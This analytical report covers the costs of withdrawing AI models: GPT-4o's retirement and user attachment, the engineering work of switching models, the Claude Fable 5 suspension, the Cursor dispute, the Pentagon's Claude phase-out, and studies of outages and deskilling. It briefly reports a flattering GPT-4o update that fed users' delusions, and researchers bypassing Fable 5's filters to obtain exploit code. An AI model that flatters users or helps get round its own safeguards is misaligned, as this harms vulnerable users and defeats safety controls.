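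This argument has some force. People usually want a fault that harms them fixed, as a driver whose brakes fail wants the car recalled, but people harmed by flattery may enjoy it. The users most exposed to the fault may therefore be the ones who most want to keep the model. If so, their testimony that it is good for them counts for less than it normally would.

But if every protest counts as a symptom, no user can give evidence in the model's favour. A novelist who missed GPT-4o because it was better at dialogue would look the same as someone whose delusions it had fed. Telling them apart requires evidence other than the protest itself, and the clinical comparison is mixed, since GPT-4o was worse at noticing a crisis but better at avoiding unsafe advice. Nobody appears to have measured how much harm, if any, the extra six months caused.

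Naito claims more generally that attachment shortens the time in which a company or regulator can change a system without much resistance. Once people treat a model as a companion, they may experience a safety update as the loss of someone close, and the provider may keep an old model running to avoid their anger. Naito supports this by comparing four cases, including the 2023 changes to Replika, a companion app. Changes to systems that people were not attached to brought complaints about performance or cost, while the changes to Replika and GPT-4o brought something closer to grief. Naito chose the four cases and judged the level of attachment in each, so they illustrate the claim more than they test it.

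The April 2025 rollback fits Naito's claim. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update after four days, so nobody had used that version for long. The change was also easier to accept because users got back a model they had been using the week before.

The dispute over routing is the clearest sign that users resisted a safety measure. OpenAI presented the router as a way to handle sensitive conversations better, and it let the company withdraw GPT-4o from those conversations while leaving it on the menu. In Wu's collection, 5,746 posts, about 21% of those that made a demand, called for an end to changes in how the model behaved or for a remedy for their effects. The category covers other adjustments as well as routing and safety mechanisms, so not all of those posts opposed a safety measure. A further 976 posts asked for long-term preservation or independent use, a category that included publishing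 GPT-4o's weights. If OpenAI had published them, nobody could have withdrawn the model again.

Still, the case does not show that attachment can prevent a withdrawal. OpenAI had presented the August change as an upgrade, so giving way meant reversing a product decision. It might have held firm if it had called GPT-4o dangerous. In February, OpenAI went ahead even though posting under the hashtag rose to its highest level in Wu's eight months of data. A legal order leaves a company less room to give way. Anthropic, for example, announced its suspension of Fable 5 on the day the government's order arrived. Attachment made GPT-4o's retirement slower and harder for OpenAI, and it would probably do the same to a safety withdrawal that a company was free to postpone.

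Naito recommends gradual changes, clear schedules and a short period in which the old and new models are both available. Paying users of GPT-4o had about six months with both, and the protest still peaked at the end. This may be because they learned the end date only two weeks before, and so had little reason to switch earlier. More time with a companion may also make it harder to give up. A company that expects to need a quick withdrawal would do better to check a model for flattery before releasing it widely than to rely on a long transition.

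### The complaints over GPT-5.6

OpenAI met similar objections in November 2026, when it set a retirement date for GPT-5.6. Infobae's *ChatGPT se renueva* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol will become the default and that subscribers can use GPT-5.6 Sol until it leaves ChatGPT on 23 December. *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (Blake, 2026) reports that fans find the replacement inferior and that users called the change painful.

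The complaints are more practical this time, though the press again describes mourning. Infobae counts hundreds of posts on X and Reddit asking OpenAI to keep the model. Some users say that GPT-6 condenses text too much and loses nuance, and others say that GPT-5.6 is more reliable for cybersecurity work. Anyone could check these claims by giving both models the same tasks, but that would have done little for the user who missed Rui. A security analyst whose results get worse has lost something real, but another model could replace GPT-5.6 if it did the job as well.

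It is too early to say how far the two cases differ. No study of the GPT-5.6 posts has appeared, and journalists may have favored practical complaints or missed personal ones. The "hundreds of posts" from the first days can't be compared with the tens of thousands that Wu gathered over eight months.

The two cases also don't show how often people object when a model is retired. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026 and automatically moved existing conversations to its successors. In May it announced that it would retire GPT-4.5 and o3 over the summer, describing them as older models with limited use. Researchers and reporters write about the retirements that upset people, so a list of famous cases will make losing a model look harder for users than it usually is.

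## What makes a model hard to replace inside software and organisations?

When OpenAI retires a model from ChatGPT, it moves users to a successor and they can keep using the app. A company that has built the model into its own software has to make the switch itself. The difficulty usually comes more from what the company has built around the model, and from who has to approve the replacement, than from the model itself. Timescales vary widely. In 2026, Anthropic's customers lost Claude Fable 5 in under five hours, while the Pentagon allowed itself six months to stop using Anthropic's products.

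### Replacing a model step by step

If the vendor of the clinic's letter-writing software learns that its model will shut down in six months, it first has to find every place where the software calls the model. Programs specify a model by an identifier such as "gpt-5", which engineers may have typed into dozens of files. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), a guide for system administrators, recommends searching code, configuration files and scheduled scripts, but warns that this can miss identifiers in password stores and automated build systems. A vendor that keeps the identifier in a single setting can make the next change by editing one line.

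The vendor also has to work out which deadline applies. Patel (2026) asked about this on Microsoft's support forum, in *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*, within a day of GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT. According to the accepted answer, Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, sets its own retirement dates for OpenAI's models. Standard deployments of GPT-4o would stop on 31 March 2026 and other kinds on 1 October. GPT-4o therefore had four closing dates, depending on how a customer reached it: February in ChatGPT, the two Azure dates, and January 2027 in OpenAI's own API.

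The prompts, the written instructions that the software sends with each request, also make a model hard to replace because engineers adjust them to that model's habits. If the old model often left out the date of the next appointment, the prompt may contain three instructions to include it, and a more literal model may then print the date three times. The vendor can find out which instructions are still needed only by testing the prompt on the new model.

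Small mismatches in tool definitions and output formats are more likely to break the software. A tool definition describes, in a fixed format, an action that the model can request, such as looking up an appointment. The software also has to read the model's reply, so one misplaced field can stop a letter from going out. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), changing the identifier is enough for most code, but there are exceptions. GPT-5 accepted "minimal" as a setting for how much it should reason before answering. GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna don't offer that setting, and GPT-6.2 Sol rejects requests that set it to "none". Terra also handles tool calls only through OpenAI's Responses API, so some vendors will have to change their tool code even if they stay with OpenAI. Another provider will usually have its own formats, so switching to one requires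 more conversion.

Fine-tuning means training a model further on a customer's own examples, such as 5,000 letters that doctors have corrected. OpenAI shuts down a fine-tuned model on the same day as the model it was built on. If the customer kept the examples, it can use them again, but it has to pay for new training and check the result.

Testing a new model is slow because serious mistakes are rare. Suppose the new model makes a serious mistake in 2% of letters and the old model in 1%. If a doctor checks 50 of the new model's letters, there is a 36% chance that none contains a serious mistake. The doctor would have to check 149 letters to bring that chance below 5%, and many more to show that the new model is worse than the old one.

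An average can also hide a change. The clinical comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini was in effect a small model swap with unchanged prompts. A company that tested only for warmth would have missed the drop in safety in the conversation about panic attacks.

The replacement may also cost more to run. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of one. Suppose the vendor's software sends the model 100 million tokens a month and gets 20 million back. At the prices TecAdmin lists, GPT-5 mini would cost $65 a month and OpenAI's recommended replacement, Terra, $200. Luna would cost $20, but the vendor would have to test whether its letters are good enough.

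Finally, someone has to approve the new model. A clinic might need to know where patient data goes, how long the provider keeps it and who is liable for a wrong dose. Most of these questions concern the provider, so a new model from the same company may need little further review. Fable 5 was an exception because Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data to study attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic said this policy change had real drawbacks. A clinic that had promised its patients immediate deletion would have needed a new legal review even though its provider was the same.

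The steps compare roughly like this:

| Step | New model, same provider | New provider |
|---|---|---|
| Find every call to the model | Yes | Yes, and set up new accounts and access keys |
| Rewrite prompts | Often | Almost always |
| Convert settings, tool definitions and output formats | A few, sometimes | Usually most of them |
| Repeat fine-tuning | Yes, if the old model had any | Yes, if the new provider offers it |
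| Test again | Yes | Yes |
| Renew security and legal approval | If the terms or data handling change | Yes, from the beginning |

### Snapshots, aliases and routers

How often the vendor goes through these steps depends partly on the name its software uses for the model. If the software uses a fixed snapshot, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, the vendor can prepare for one large move before the shutdown date. If it uses an alias, which the provider can point at a newer model, the vendor never has to change the name, but its test results may go out of date without anyone noticing.

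Providers also differ in what they do after a model's retirement date. Once OpenAI shuts down GPT-5 in its API, scheduled for 11 December 2026, requests for it will return an error. Google has scheduled requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to be redirected automatically to other models from 1 December. TecAdmin warns that code will keep working but that answers, speed and cost will change. Azure customers can choose to stay on one version or upgrade automatically when it expires.

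If a wrong letter from the clinic would do more harm than a late one, returning an error is safer than redirecting requests to a new model. An error stops the letters, and someone will probably ring the vendor within minutes. A redirect keeps the letters going out, but if the new model words doses differently, a patient may be the first to notice.

The vendor could also run its own routing layer, similar to ChatGPT's router, so that model B takes over within seconds if model A fails. This works only if the vendor has already adapted its prompts to B, tested B and had it approved, so the vendor must do the work of switching before the withdrawal instead of after. A router is useless if both models come from a provider that has cut the vendor off.

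### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. It had the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards for general use. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. To leave a margin for error, Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the filters. By Anthropic's account, they got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

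The US government learned of the Amazon report, and on Friday 12 June it barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Since Anthropic couldn't check who was a foreign national, it cut off everyone.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison published the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model replied just before 9:58 p.m., and at 9:59 the script got an error. For his account, at least, the cutoff came four hours and 38 minutes after the order. In the error message, Anthropic asked users to switch to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, but it did not redirect the request there. A person could switch in a moment, but software running unattended would have stopped unless its developers had planned a fallback.

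Anthropic complied but objected. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided the process is statutory, transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards. The company doubted that any provider could make safeguards perfect, and argued that recalling every model with one narrow bypass would therefore stop essentially all new releases.

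According to Anthropic's later tests, other models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code, even its own small Haiku 4.5. But the tests don't rule out that a bypass that reveals something harmless might later reveal something worse, and officials may have wanted time to find out. That could justify a short suspension, but it would not answer the complaint that nobody explained the reasons.

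On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, after an absence of 19 days by McCann's count (2026, *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*). Anthropic had trained the model's new filter with the government's involvement, and reports that it blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms.

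The terms of use had changed as well. Most subscribers could use up to half of their weekly limit on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which they needed usage credits. McCann points out that standard enterprise seats included no allowance. Customers who used the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer for it. A company that put Fable 5 back into its software therefore had to redo some testing and budgeting, even though the model's name was the same.

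Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models kept running during the 19 days, so a business that lost access could have moved to Opus 4.8 that night. McCann therefore goes too far in describing businesses in Europe and Asia as locked out of their AI infrastructure for the full period with no recourse. The article also quotes a company founder who advises customers to plan a second model into their contracts. In June a second model from Anthropic would have been enough, but a second Anthropic model would not help against an order covering the whole provider.

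The case is good evidence that a company can withdraw a closed model from all its users in one evening, but poor evidence about deep dependence, because no member of the public had used Fable 5 for more than about three days. A business that lost it on Friday could return to whatever it had been using that Monday, with its old prompts, tests and approvals still in place. Anthropic wrote that it had deployed the model to "hundreds of millions of people", but that figure counts everyone who could use it, not just those who had rebuilt their work around it. Neither of the company's statements includes figures on how many customers moved to Opus 4.8, went to a competitor or simply waited. Suspending a model that companies had been building on for a year would be a much harder test.

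### OpenAI and Cursor

The Fable 5 order withdrew one model and did not affect the provider's other products. In its dispute with Cursor, by contrast, OpenAI planned to stop supplying its models to a single product while selling them everywhere else. Cursor is a code editor in which programmers can choose between AI models from several companies.

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in mid-August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to end its supply contract with Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership, and that 76 days was the longest notice the contract allowed. OpenAI doubted that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, citing Elon Musk's admission under oath that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had broken them. It also decided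 not to supply Cursor with future models, including Astra, which was about to come out.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) describes two options for programmers who wanted to stay with OpenAI. They could connect Cursor to their own OpenAI account and pay for each request, which would keep the chat and the coding agent but not autocomplete, automations or cloud agents. Or they could install OpenAI's own coding extension inside Cursor. Programmers with no strong preference could pick another company's model from the menu.

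Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, played down the loss of OpenAI's models by citing a figure of 5%. Tom's Guide reports this as OpenAI's share of Cursor's model traffic, while Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports it as the share of customers. The difference matters because if every customer sent one request in 20 to OpenAI, the share of traffic would be 5% but every customer would lose something. Truell also had a commercial reason to make the loss sound small. Still, Anthropic promised to keep adding computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, so a shortage of substitutes looked unlikely.

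The cutoff never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without giving a new cutoff date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement. Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, will offer the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports stronger protections on how people may use the models and their outputs, but neither company disclosed the financial terms. According to Clubic, the news site TechCrunch guessed that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public, but nothing confirms this.

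Because OpenAI cancelled the withdrawal, nobody could observe how users would have managed without the model. Teams that spent October moving to another model did work they could have avoided by ignoring the notice. After a few reversals like this, customers may take less notice of the next deadline, even if the provider sets it for safety reasons.

### The order to stop using Claude

The US government had a harder time withdrawing completely from one provider. Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in the summer of 2025, and Claude was the first AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks. In February 2026, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reported that the military used ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok only on unclassified systems.

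Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" by 27 February 2026, and it refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. On the 27th, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

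News reports disagreed about how long the agencies had to stop using Anthropic's products. PBS reported that most had to stop at once and that the Pentagon had six months. KSL's *Trump says he is directing federal agencies to cease use of Anthropic*, which carried a Reuters report, said other agencies that used the products also had six months. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a supply chain risk. On 6 March, the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, by 2 September.

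Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump's directive* (2026) reported that the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services soon confirmed they would stop using Claude. Civilian agencies mostly seem to have used it for work that many models can do. FedScoop mentions analytical reports and charts at the Commerce Department, a trial of coding help at a national laboratory, and document summaries at the border agency, where Anthropic was one of several vendors. These offices probably lost little beyond the cost of switching to another model.

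People disagreed about how hard replacing Claude would be for the Pentagon. A source close to Palantir, a large defence software company, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that swapping the models was simple. But replacements also have to be certified for classified networks, which Joe Saunders, who runs the security contractor RunSafe, estimated could take 12 to 18 months, according to Circlo. Meanwhile, some staff went back to analysing large datasets in Excel.

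Fine Day Radio reports that Palantir also had to replace Claude in Maven, its platform for analysing intelligence and coordinating weapons, and rebuild parts of the software. Palantir's engineers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build Maven. Developers elsewhere in the department lost custom agents they had designed to process large amounts of data. Circlo and Fine Day Radio both appear to retell a single Reuters report, so their agreement adds little evidence.

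Part of the difficulty came from the model itself. Air Force Times (2026) reports that Pentagon staff and contractors thought Claude was better than the alternatives. Some delayed replacing it, and others prepared to return to it once the dispute was over. Waiting made sense if they expected a settlement, because they would otherwise have had to switch away and back. An official had also conceded to Axios that other companies were behind in specialised government uses. None of these people published a comparison, so it's hard to say how large Claude's lead was.

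In August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, so the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. After that ruling, a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

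Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was less categorical on 20 November. Asked on television whether the department used Claude at all, he said it did not use it for war activities, supply chain activities or the things Anthropic refuses to do, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Two days earlier, the government had opposed Anthropic's request for the full appeals court to rehear the case, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

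If the department did stop in the autumn, it took less time than Saunders had estimated for certification alone. He may have been too pessimistic, or some work may have gone undone. The Pentagon was also negotiating in February to bring other companies' models onto classified networks, which would have given it a head start. The spokesperson's one-sentence statement is compatible with all of these explanations.

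The phase-out is awkward for anyone who relies on withdrawal as a safety measure. Nextgov's *Trump directs government to 'immediately cease' using Anthropic technology* (2026) noted that Hegseth did not explain why a supply chain risk could stay on classified networks for six more months. The likely reason is that the military needed it. Michael told Fortune (2026) that the Pentagon's leaders had been startled to learn how much they relied on one software provider with no alternative. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the appeals court accepted the department's fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing tasks the military considered authorised. That risk would come from the provider, so replacing one Claude model with another would not remove it.

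### Where the dependence lay

If each of these customers had received an equally good model from another company the next morning, free of charge, Fable 5's users would have gained little, since they still had last week's model and everything they had built for it. Most Cursor users could already choose such a model from the menu. The programmers with the most to lose were those who wanted OpenAI's models inside autocomplete or cloud agents, features that worked only through Cursor's own supply contract, so they depended on both the interface and that contract.

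The Pentagon would have gained the most from the free model, but it could not have used it on classified networks until it had certified it. It would also have had to repair Maven and rebuild its developers' agents. Its dependence therefore came mostly from having approved one provider and from software that people had built with that provider's tools. A smaller, unmeasured part came from Claude itself. Until a replacement was approved, some staff fell back on Excel, although several companies sold models that could have done the work. For those staff, losing one provider was for a time much the same as losing AI help with the task altogether.

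## What happens to people's work when AI is taken away altogether?

No country has withdrawn AI altogether, so nobody has seen how that would affect people's work. The nearest evidence comes from a national ban on one chatbot, outages that lasted hours, and studies of people who used AI for a while and then had to manage without it. People worked more slowly or postponed tasks, and their output usually recovered within days, often because the AI came back or they found a workaround. There are early signs that some people also lose skills or never learn them, but none of these studies lasted long enough to show how bad a long withdrawal would be.

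### What a drop in performance can mean

Before her clinic bought any AI, a doctor wrote 25 letters a day. With AI she writes 40. If the clinic loses all its AI and she goes back to 25, she is slower than she was with AI but has lost no skill. If she manages only 20, she is deskilled. A younger colleague who trained with AI from the start writes 12 letters a day without it. He hasn't lost a skill, because he never learned to write letters quickly by himself.

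| Effect | Who to compare the person with | Letters a day | Has the fallback shrunk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than with AI | The same doctor last week | 25 instead of 40 | No |
| Worse than before AI | The same doctor before the clinic had AI | 20 instead of 25 | Yes |
| Never learned the skill | A doctor who trained without AI | 12 instead of 25 | Yes |

A manager who assumed that each doctor could still write 25 letters a day would expect 50 and get 32. Deskilling and a lack of training both lower the value of unaided work in the formula for withdrawal cost.

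To detect either, researchers need a record of people's work from before they had AI, or a comparison group that learned without it. If they only compare the week before AI was withdrawn with the week after, they can't distinguish a deskilled doctor from one who does worse only because a useful tool is gone.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, arguing that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train its models. It lifted the ban in late April after OpenAI responded to its concerns. Two economists used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a website where people store code and work on it together.

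The claim that Italian programmers' output fell by half comes from Kreitmeir and Raschky's first analysis, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), which compared over 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. The 50% refers only to releases, which are finished versions of software that others can download. On an average day, about 2.4% of users who listed a company or other organisation published a release. In Italy, that chance fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about half, over the first two working days of the ban. Over the next three, the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. Total activity did not clearly change, and users who listed no organisation showed no clear change on any measure.

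The economists have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They used data on more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at the four working days between the ban and Easter. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of the code Italians produced. But Italians closed fewer issues, which are reports of bugs or unfinished tasks. Their chance of closing one on a given day fell by about a third, or 0.45 percentage points from an average of 1.42%.

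Less experienced users produced slightly more without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. One possible reason is that ChatGPT was often wrong about code in 2023. In a test of 517 programming questions cited by Kreitmeir and Raschky, 52% of its answers were incorrect, and readers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. A beginner who stopped following bad advice might well improve. But the economists couldn't see who had used ChatGPT, and their measure of experience was rough, since they counted anyone who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later as less experienced.

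The same two economists studied the same ban twice, finding a 50% fall the first time and no overall effect the second, so neither result is strong evidence. Releases are rare, so a change over two days can easily be due to chance.

Even a precise result would be weak evidence of what happens when people lose AI altogether. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, kept working in Italy, and so did the rival chatbots Claude and Bard. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's country, jumped after the ban, as did use of Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. ChatGPT had also been public for only four months, so few programmers could have forgotten how to work without it.

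### Outages in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 programmers had relied on AI for much longer. In *AIDA*, Wenbin Wu (2026) compiled a list of outages at AI companies and compared it with the activity of people who write trading programs for Ethereum, a public ledger for digital currencies. These programs, or bots, try to profit from small price differences, for example by buying a currency on one exchange and selling it on another. The ledger records when someone publishes a new bot and when the bot trades, so Wu could measure how outages affected both.

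Wu's main estimate covers 8,997 Ethereum addresses and describes an outage of eight hours at OpenAI or Anthropic:

| Day | Addresses publishing a new bot, compared with usual | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |

The second dip came after the AI was working again. Wu's explanation is that a bot takes several days to write and test, so an outage delays both the bots that were almost ready and those that developers would have finished two days later.

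Developers' four-day total was about 15% below normal, but the interval runs from 31% below to almost no change, and a second way of calculating the interval gives one that includes no change. The total would have been normal if developers had only postponed their work and caught up by the third day, so it isn't clear whether the work was lost or just late.

During outages, existing bots kept making arbitrage trades, which exploit price differences, at 0.99 times the usual rate. Liquidations, forced sales of a borrower's collateral, were well below their usual level, but they depend on falling prices, and the drop in liquidations did not clearly start and end with the outages.

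The effect of withdrawing AI depends on whether software needs AI to run or was only built with it. When developers use AI to build a bot that runs without it, an outage delays new bots but the old ones keep running. A clinic whose software needs a model for every letter can't produce any letters during an outage. A country that withdrew all AI would keep most of the ordinary software that AI had helped to write, but programmers would have to maintain it without AI.

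The ledger doesn't show which developers used AI, or whether they switched to another provider when theirs failed. If many switched, losing every provider would have delayed more bots than Wu measured. Crypto traders are also an unusual group, and one person may control several addresses.

Some outages have shown the opposite of deskilling. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months. When the assistant went down, they kept their faster pace, apparently because they had learned from it. Similarly, if the doctor in the example had picked up better phrasing from her AI's drafts, she might write 30 letters a day without it rather than 25.

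*AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a working paper, analyses Reddit discussions of the ChatGPT outage of December 2024 and describes a mix of emotional attachment and practical reliance. Like the posts about GPT-4o, these discussions come from people who chose to complain in public, and nobody measured their work.

### Four days without a chatbot

An outage ends without warning, and users can often switch to a competitor. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) came closer to withdrawing a whole capability class. The researchers asked frequent users in South Korea to give up every service that uses a large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, for four working days. Ten people completed the study: six students, a DJ, a content creator, a junior software developer and a private English teacher. They wrote in a diary whenever they wanted to use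 AI, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

Participants postponed many tasks, in one student's case until the study was over. They also accepted lower standards in their reading and writing, and the same student decided that her emails to her professor didn't need perfect English. Searching the web felt laborious. Preparing materials took the English teacher much longer than she had expected, so she had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime.

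Some participants couldn't do certain tasks at all. One undergraduate had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT and said she would have refused to join the study if she had had one due that week. The junior developer said he couldn't catch a bug. All ten participants said that AI had hindered learning or skill development.

The withdrawal also brought some benefits. Participants understood their work better because they had to reason through it themselves, and they felt the results were their own. They had been reluctant to ask colleagues for help, fearing they would seem lazy, but two of those who asked found people more helpful than AI.

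Oh and colleagues argue that the difficulties reflect work that people have reorganised around AI and are not evidence of lost skill. That is fair, because they measured neither output nor ability and had no record from before the participants used AI. The undergraduate's account does suggest that she never learned to code unaided, but she was estimating an ability she hadn't tested.

Four days is also too short to show how people would respond to a permanent withdrawal. Postponing a task until AI returns makes sense only if it will return. If the withdrawal had been permanent, the student would eventually have had to do the postponed work or abandon it, and the undergraduate would have had to learn to code or change course. People who expected no return would adapt sooner, so the study probably overstates the difficulties of the first week and misses those that would come later.

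### Skills lost and skills never learned

Two studies of a different kind bear more directly on whether the fallback shrinks. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) summarises both as evidence for a mathematical model of dependence.

In a school mathematics trial that Bastani and colleagues published in 2025, some students had unrestricted use of GPT-4 for four 90-minute sessions. In a later exam without AI, they scored 17% lower than students who had never been given AI. A third group, whose AI gave hints but no direct answers, did not score lower.

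The students with unrestricted access had learned less than their classmates, though they hadn't necessarily forgotten anything. This is still a loss for a school, since a student who hasn't learned algebra can't use it when AI is taken away. But the third group's results suggest that the loss depends on how people use AI, and that better software could prevent much of it.

The second study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* in 2025, concerns colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. AI can highlight possible adenomas, which are growths that sometimes become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors. After 12 weeks of examinations with AI, the share of unaided examinations in which they found an adenoma had fallen by 21%.

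This is the clearest case here of people doing worse than before they had AI. The doctors were already experts, so a lack of training can't explain it. If an expert would have found an adenoma in 25 of every 100 patients (an illustrative figure), a 21% fall would mean missing about five of those patients. But 19 doctors is a small group, and a before-and-after comparison includes the effects of any other change over the same weeks, such as busier clinics or healthier patients. The 21% figure also doesn't show whether the doctors would have returned to their earlier detection rate after a month of practice.

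Experience with older forms of automation suggests that some skills last much longer than others. Park and colleagues cite research in which 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness after years of relying on the autopilot, although their ability to fly by hand had held up well. The effects of a long withdrawal of AI would probably be uneven in the same way. A clinic's staff might type as fast as ever but take longer to notice which test result needs an urgent letter.

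### A model in which skill collapses

Park and colleagues use these findings to argue that dependence on AI can reach a point of no return. Their model follows two quantities over time. H is human skill, from 0 for none to 1 for full competence, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. Skill changes according to this equation:

change in H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part represents learning. It contains 1 − D because people learn only from the tasks they still do themselves. They also learn faster if they already know something, and slow down as they approach full competence. The second part represents forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting, and ε is a small allowance, usually 0.01, for people who start from nothing.

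Suppose the doctor's skill is 0.8 and her learning and forgetting rates, α and β, are both 0.05. If she delegates a tenth of her letters, learning adds about 0.007 per time step and forgetting takes away 0.004, so she improves. If she delegates half, learning adds 0.004 and forgetting takes away 0.02, so her skill falls, and if she keeps delegating half it eventually settles at about 0.1.

In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when the people around them delegate more. The AI's ability, K, also runs from 0 to 1.

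In simulations of 100 people with different values of K, skill stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but ended at 0.594 when K was 0.85, 0.162 when K was 0.90 and 0.045 when K was 0.95. Park and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.85 and call this the enrichment paradox, because a better AI leaves people much less capable. They estimate K by dividing AI scores on four tests by those of human experts, which gives 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025.

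The data do not test this threshold, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that it remains a hypothesis. They write that current evidence supports the rates at which skill decays, but there are reasons to doubt that claim.

One problem is that each forgetting rate comes from a single figure. The school trial's 17% over four sessions gives a β of 0.047 per session, but those students had learned less than their classmates, and the model treats the difference as forgetting. The 38% for pilots is the share who failed a test, which the model treats as a 38% loss of skill.

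Park and colleagues' larger test uses school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. Their model fits these scores well with only three adjustable numbers, but the technology it considers here is the internet, not AI. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the scores don't show how students who had it performed. Countries where internet use spread faster may also have differed in many other ways, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish what caused the decline in scores.

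The threshold also depends on details of the simulation. Without random variation, highly skilled people in the model keep their skills for any K below 1. Park and colleagues explain that chance fluctuations cause people to lose their skills at a lower K. People's starting skill may matter too. The simulated people begin at about 0.8, which is above an AI at 0.75 but below one at 0.90.

Park and colleagues' model predicts that people who give up AI would recover lost skill slowly, but it doesn't support the paper's claim that a society would need centuries to recover from a decade of delegation. In the supplement, they estimate that people who start from zero and give up AI completely would take about 2,000 time units to reach a skill of 0.5. Even if learning never sped up from its starting rate, they would need only 1,000. In the model it does speed up, and solving the equation with the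 same values (α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01) gives about 92 units. With forgetting also at 0.05, skill would take about 92 units of complete delegation to fall from full to 0.01, and recovery from there to 0.5 would take 77.8 units, the figure reported in the paper's main text.

Park and colleagues also claim that doing 20% of tasks without AI would preserve most human skill. Their own results, with K at 0.90, show otherwise:

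| Tasks that people must do without AI | Final skill |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

With 20% practice, people keep less than two fifths of their starting skill of 0.8. That is 92% more skill than people have at the end in the "none" row, which still includes some practice because the simulated AI fails 5% of the time.

The benefit of practice depends heavily on how fast people learn compared with how fast they forget. In the skill equation, if someone always delegates 80% of tasks, their skill settles at about 0.61 when learning is ten times as fast as forgetting, and at almost zero when the speeds are equal. The four studies behind the forgetting rates didn't measure how fast people learn, so they don't show which case is closer to the truth. Practice very probably helps, but nobody knows yet whether one day a week is enough.

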